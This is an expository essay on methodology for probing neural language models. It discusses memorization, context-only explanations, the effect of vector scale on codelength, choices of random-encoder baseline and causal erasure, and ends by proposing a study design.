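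The two methods differ, though, because a small training set also makes the probe's predictions less certain for the words it has seen, whereas filtering does not change the probe. The part-of-speech filter is also based only on single words, not on the word combinations that Zhang and Bowman think the probe memorizes.

Words missing from the training data are mostly rare, and rare words may be harder to tag for reasons other than their absence. This is a problem for both a simple comparison of seen and unseen words and the filter. When BERT's score falls from 96.8% to 83.3% after filtering, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from losing memorized words and how much from rarity.

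Rosa and colleagues avoided this problem in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020). They split the training sentences at random into two halves and trained the probe on only one of them. "Seen" words occur only in that half, and "unseen" words occur only in the other. Because the split is random, the two groups of words are equally rare on average, so any difference in the probe's accuracy between them measures memorization.

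The method works only for fairly uncommon words. A word that occurs in *k* training sentences has about a 1 in 2^*k* chance of being unseen, which is 1 in 8 for three sentences and 1 in 1,024 for ten. Common words almost always occur in both halves, so they drop out of the comparison.

Rosa and colleagues applied this to a transformer they had trained to translate Czech into English. They probed its word embeddings and its final encoder vectors for part of speech, and repeated each measurement with ten random splits. The table shows the accuracies (%) for the smallest and largest training sets.

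| Vectors and probe | Seen, 50 sentences | Unseen, 50 sentences | Seen, 30,000 sentences | Unseen, 30,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, linear | 98.5 | 74.3 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Word embeddings, MLP | 98.5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 94.2 |
| Final vectors, linear | 90.5 | 87.3 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Final vectors, MLP | 97.7 | 93.3 | 97.7 | 96.1 |

With the word embeddings, the linear probe does 24 points better on seen words than on unseen words when it has 50 training sentences, and 5 points better when it has 30,000. With the final vectors, the difference is never more than 4.4 points, and it disappears for the linear probe with the largest training set. Rosa and colleagues conclude that stronger probes memorize more. Their results support this for the final vectors, but for the word embeddings the linear probe shows a larger difference than the stronger probe at every training size.

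As the training set grows, the linear probe on word embeddings improves from 74.3% to 88.0% accuracy on the unseen words, even though these words are new to it at every training size. A small training set therefore not only leaves more of the test words new but also makes the probe worse at tagging new words, because it has had fewer examples from which to learn what similar words have in common. Filtering captures only the first effect, while a learning curve or an online codelength includes both.

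They also suggest that a pretrained encoder depends little on memorized words once the probe has plenty of labels. If the same is true of BERT, most of its 13-point loss after filtering is because the remaining words are rare. The comparison is rough, since the language, the tags and the encoder are all different.

Rosa and colleagues did not test a random encoder. With random embeddings, extra training sentences should help much less with unseen words. Running their split on a pretrained encoder, a fully random copy and a copy with trained embeddings would show how much each relies on memorized words, without confusing new words with rare ones.

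## Whether ease of extraction shows what pretraining has learned

A random split like Rosa and colleagues' can separate memorized words from new ones, but it doesn't settle what an easily learned property shows about the encoder. Researchers who accept the same learning curves can still disagree about whether the encoder represents grammar, whether the gap comes from the scale of its vectors, which random encoder is a fair baseline, and whether the network uses the property.

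### Grammar or neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) argue in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that a single word's vector can contain a good part of the sentence. They therefore reject the inference that if a probe finds a word's grammatical role, the encoder must already have worked out the grammar. Many researchers draw this inference because a probe usually receives one word's vector at a time and so can't compare the words of a sentence.

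They trained small probes to name a word's neighbours from its vector alone, choosing among 8,282 possible words. The table gives the accuracies (%).

| Vectors | Previous word | Next word | Two words away | Three words away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, embedding layer | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| BERT, best layer for each | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |

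Kunz and Kuhlmann regard these figures as conservative. A probe that predicts "dogs" when the neighbouring word is "dog" is scored as wrong, even though it has most of the information it would need for a grammatical task.

They then propose the context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. With enough labelled examples, it could learn that a word between "the" and "of" is usually a noun. They argue that anyone who claims to find linguistic structure should first rule out this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines can't rule it out. Random word vectors and ELMo's layer 0 contain no context, and random tags don't depend on context, so a probe may beat all of these baselines just by using the neighbours.

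A random encoder is a stronger baseline because its vectors encode the neighbouring words. But the pretrained encoder may store the same words in a form the probe can use more easily, and the probe would then learn faster even if the encoder represented no grammar. On this view, a strong baseline helps measure how hard the task is to learn, but it can't show what structure the vectors contain.

Zhang and Bowman's word-identity test counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, since their random LSTMs were better than pretrained ones for identifying neighbouring words but worse for tagging. The version in which pretrained encoders store neighbours in a more convenient form is consistent with that result, but a form convenient for tagging would treat "the", "a" and "this" alike. An encoder that stores neighbours that way has grouped words by grammatical class, which is a good part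 of what people mean by knowing grammar.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also have evidence against treating fast learning as a sign of structure. If it were one, BERT's contextual layers should have their largest lead over its embedding layer (layer 0) when labels are scarce. On two dependency tasks, layer 6 was the best layer with plenty of data, but layer 0 beat it with up to 1,024 examples when the probe had to name the grammatical link, and with up to 512 when it had to detect one. An informal look at the errors suggested that the probes on layer 0 learned the simplest links faster, such as the one between a noun and its determiner. Words like "the" are probably represented more clearly there. The first part of a learning curve may therefore depend more on how clearly the vectors identify words than on grammar.

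### Difficulty as a fact about the vectors

The reply is that how hard a property is to learn from a representation is a fact about the representation, however we define "encoding". Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, give a useful way to state this. Like Pimentel and colleagues, they split the probe's loss into the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known and the probe's own error, KL(*p*‖*q*). But they use the split to defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction, which Pimentel and colleagues had rejected.

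If a pretrained and a random encoder both give distinct vectors to distinct sentences, the remaining uncertainty is the same for both. Any difference in loss then comes from the probe's error, which Zhu and Rudzicz associate with the probe learning the task. But both encoders were tested with the same probe, labels and training procedure, so only the vectors differed. How closely a given probe fits after a given number of labels is therefore a property of the vectors relative to that probe. Kunz and Kuhlmann accept conclusions of this kind. They suggest describing vectors as containing features that are more or less helpful for a task, and they name codelength as one attempt to measure this helpfulness on a sounder basis.

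Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "encode", which no experiment will settle, but the context-only hypothesis is testable. A researcher could train a probe on only the trained embeddings of a word and its three neighbours on each side, then compare it with the pretrained encoder's probe on items where the decisive word is farther away. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", for example, the subject is five words before the verb. If the pretrained encoder's probe needed far fewer labels on such items, nearby words could not explain its advantage.

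### Content or geometry

Encoders can hold the same information in the same arrangement and still differ in codelength because their vectors differ in scale. Suppose a linear probe needs a single feature, and Alice and Bob's prior for its weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training gives the weight a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, sending it takes

KL = (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / (2 ln 2) bits

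For a weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, this gives the 6.6 bits of the earlier example. If the feature is ten times smaller, the probe needs a weight of 10 to make the same predictions, but a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough. The term in μ² rises from 0.7 to 72.1 bits, while the lower precision saves only about 3 bits, so the weight now takes 74.7 bits.

The feature has lost no information, since multiplying it by ten restores it. The extra 68 bits come from a mismatch between the prior and the scale of the vectors, and they disappear if Alice and Bob choose a prior with a standard deviation of 10. With ample data, the probe still learns the large weight, because a smaller one would add more bits to the labels than it saved. With few labels, the weight stays small and the predictions are less confident, so some of the extra bits go to encoding the labels instead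 of the weight.

The figure of 68 bits doesn't apply to Voita and Titov's variational code, which uses priors designed to remove whole neurons. The online code has no explicit penalty on weights, but its length depends on the learning algorithm, as Donoway and colleagues point out, and scale affects learning too. Voita and Titov trained their probes with Adam, which usually changes each weight by at most about the learning rate per step. At their rate of 0.001, a weight needs roughly 1,000 steps to get from 0 to 1 and 10,000 to get to 10. A probe that stops early on a small block of labels may never reach weights that large.

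Kunz and Kuhlmann found an effect of this kind. ELMo's layer 1, which has 1,024 dimensions, gave better accuracy than its 512-dimensional embedding layer at every training size. They then joined each embedding to a copy of itself, which adds no information. The doubled embeddings beat layer 1 until the probe had about 2,000 examples, though their final accuracy hardly changed (72.9% against 72.7%, with 85.7% for layer 1). The doubled embeddings probably did better early on because each copy of a feature has its own weight and both weights move at every step, so the probe learns about twice as fast.

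The clearest evidence that feature scale affects comparisons with random encoders comes from vision. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probed DINOv3, a pretrained image model, and a randomly initialized copy for the positions of people and animals in 20,000 computer-drawn scenes. The random copy's vectors had 14 to 29 times less variance than the pretrained model's, so its features were typically about four or five times smaller. The probes used ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights much as a normal prior does. With the same penalty for both encoders, the probes explained 88% of the variation in position with the pretrained model and 33% with the random copy. Tuning the penalty for each encoder raised these figures to 91% and 66%, so more than half of the original gap came from the penalty.

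A gap of 25 points remained, so scale did not fully explain the difference. But these are final scores and don't show how many labels either probe needed. No published comparison of pretrained and random encoders by codelength or learning curve appears to have put both sets of vectors on the same scale first. Voita and Titov don't mention doing so. Whitney and colleagues rescaled their digit representations, but none of those came from a random encoder. Kutluozen and colleagues standardized and whitened their vectors only for the reverse task of predicting the vectors from the positions. Positions still explained 18% of the variation in the pretrained model's vectors and 2% in the random copy's, and standardizing hardly changed either figure.

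Whitening transforms vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It adds no bits to the description length, because Bob already has all the vectors and can compute the transformation without labels. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for whitening. It shows that after whitening, a single quantity controls the expected error of a simple classifier trained on a few examples. Without whitening, rescaling the coordinates can change that quantity.

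But whitening enlarges the directions in which the vectors vary least, which helps if those directions carry the property and hurts if they carry noise. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that whitening lowered accuracy for all eight models on all seven datasets, by up to 11 points. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) finds that a common type of linear probe favours high-variance features, and that removing this bias can help when those features are misleading.

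It is also unclear which differences between encoders' vectors a fair comparison should remove. The overall scale of the vectors is mostly an arbitrary result of how the weights were set, and dividing by one number removes it. Whitening also evens out the relative size of different directions, which could remove part of what the encoder learned in pretraining, because pretraining may have made useful properties large. Comparing raw, rescaled and whitened vectors would show how much of the gap between pretrained and randomly initialized encoders comes from overall scale and how much from the relative size of directions.

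### Choosing the random encoder

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that different random baselines suit different questions, and that researchers should report which one they chose. The main random baselines for a language model differ in what they preserve.

| Baseline | What it keeps from the pretrained model | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Architecture and the way it splits text into tokens | Everything pretraining contributed |
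| Embeddings kept, other weights redrawn | Architecture, tokens and word vectors | What pretraining contributed above the embeddings |
| Trained weights shuffled within each matrix | Architecture, tokens and the sizes of the weights | How pretraining arranged the weights |
| Checkpoint from early in training | Whatever the model had learned by then | What later training added |

Randomly rotating the pretrained vectors would be a poor baseline for this purpose, because a rotation preserves every distance between vectors and a linear probe can undo it.

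The term "redrawn" also doesn't specify the distribution of the new weights. Zhang and Bowman draw them uniformly, and Voita and Titov use orthonormal matrices, but there are other options. GPT-2-style transformers usually start with normally distributed weights whose standard deviation is 0.02 or less. With weights that small, an attention head attends almost equally to all the words available to it, so its output is close to their average. Larger weights would make the heads more selective, which might make their output easier or harder for a probe to learn from.

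A more basic problem is that random layers can do more than a probe on them reveals. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the inner layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting values and trained only the input embeddings and the final readout. The table gives the median test accuracy (%) over ten random draws.

| Task | Everything trained | Embeddings and readout trained | Readout alone trained |
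|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers modulo 199 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Recall the value that followed a marker | 100.0 | 100.0 | 17.7 |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 27.3 |
| Check whether parentheses balance | 92.3 | 100.0 | 92.3 |

Training the readout alone is the closest of these to probing a random encoder. On modular addition, a model trained this way got 47.9% of the training sums right but did no better than chance on new ones, so it had only memorized. Yet the same kind of random layers supported a perfect solution when given suitable inputs. Zhong and Andreas conclude that some of what these tasks require is present before training and only needs the right encoding of the input.

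A low probing score on a random encoder therefore doesn't show that its layers are incapable of the computation. The baseline that keeps the pretrained embeddings has the same weakness, because those embeddings were trained together with the pretrained layers and may not suit random ones. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* avoids this problem by training the embeddings on the probing task in both models. The encoder is then no longer fully frozen, so the codelength also has to cover what the embeddings learn. The online code can do this if Bob has the sentences and the random weights, since he can retrain the embeddings along with the probe.

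Random layers have limits, though. When Zhong and Andreas trained small transformers to memorize 262,144 arbitrary associations, the fully trained one got 80.5% right, while the one with random inner layers got 4.5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with 512-dimensional vectors predicted text about as well as a fully trained one with 32-dimensional vectors. Zhong and Andreas suggest that random layers may only support computations that fit into a few dimensions.

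Which baseline is fair depends on the claim. If the claim is that the upper layers learned about context, a randomly initialized copy that keeps the pretrained embeddings could underrate the random layers, so a second copy with embeddings trained for the task is also needed. If all these baselines fall well short of the pretrained model, the choice between them hardly matters.

### Extraction and use

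Neither codelength nor sample efficiency tests whether the network uses a property, because both depend only on the vectors, the labels and the probe. Suppose one direction in layer 6 encodes the part of speech, and we change the weights of all later layers so that they ignore that direction. The part of speech in that direction can no longer affect the model's predictions, but the vectors in layer 6 are the same as before, so neither measure changes.

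How easily a property can be extracted has some bearing on whether the model uses it. A transformer's layers apply many linear maps to their input, so a property that a linear probe can read is also available to them. This perhaps makes the model more likely to use the property, but much easily extracted information may be a by-product that the model doesn't use. For example, even a random encoder preserves word identity, though it has no trained behaviour that could use it.

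In an intervention, a researcher changes the vectors and measures the effect on the output. One method, LEACE, applies a linear transformation (plus a constant shift) so that no linear probe can get any information about the property from the vectors. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) pairs it with online codelength to study Chronos, a time-series forecasting model, on the grounds that successful probing doesn't establish causal relevance. In a language model, a researcher could erase part of speech from one layer, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next word. With 45 part-of-speech tags, the erasure needs to remove at most 44 directions. Removing 44 other directions with similar variance would show how much a change of that size worsens predictions in general.

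If the predictions get worse, the erasure may have removed something else that correlates with part of speech, and if they don't, the network may have a second route to the same information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal units both copy the input and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, although that unit would be sufficient by itself. Later layers might also recover part of speech nonlinearly, which LEACE doesn't prevent. Erasing it at several layers, separately and together, would help to rule out these possibilities.

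### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

One study of a current open-weight model, such as Olmo3 7B, could test most of these disagreements. Researchers have already run some of the necessary controls on newer models. For example, *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trains probes on Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 with random embeddings or random labels, but it plots accuracy for these controls by layer, not by number of labels.

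The study would compare the pretrained model with 20 fully random copies, 20 copies that keep the trained embeddings, and 20 with shuffled weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the *p*-value

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

where *B* is the number of copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

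Part-of-speech tagging and finding each word's grammatical head would make a good pair of tasks, since context matters much more for the second. The probes would receive each encoder's vectors in raw, rescaled and whitened form. They would include a linear probe, an MLP and a probe with the structure of an attention head, and all encoders would get the same amount of tuning. Several kinds of probe are necessary because methods for picking a single best one don't agree well. Zhu and Rudzicz compared Hewitt and Liang's criterion with Pimentel and colleagues' over more than 10,000 settings. The rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16, although Zhu and Rudzicz describe the two criteria as highly correlated.

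For every combination, the researchers would publish the full loss curve, from which anyone can compute the codelength, the surplus above a target, or the number of labels needed to reach that target. They would also report the loss separately for words the probe had seen and words it hadn't, using Rosa and colleagues' random split to keep rarity equal. They would do the same for sentences where the decisive word is nearby and sentences where it is far away.

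If the pretrained model needs a hundredth as many labels as the random copies with raw vectors, but half as many once the vectors have the same scale and each probe is tuned separately, then most of the saving came from scale. If the copies with trained embeddings match the pretrained model on part of speech but not on grammatical heads, the word vectors explain the part-of-speech result and the upper layers explain the pretrained model's lead on heads. A lead that persists on unseen words and distant heads, for every probe and every scaling, would be hard to explain by memorization or nearby words. If the ranking changes from one family of probes to another, researchers should not report a single codelength as a property of the encoder alone.

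A university group could run this study. With 61 encoders, three scalings and three probes, it needs 549 learning curves for each task and layer. Whitney and colleagues' software takes two minutes per curve on small problems, so each task and layer would take about 18 hours on one GPU, though tuning and longer vectors would multiply that time. The erasure test would add little computing time, because only the pretrained model makes useful predictions that erasure could damage.
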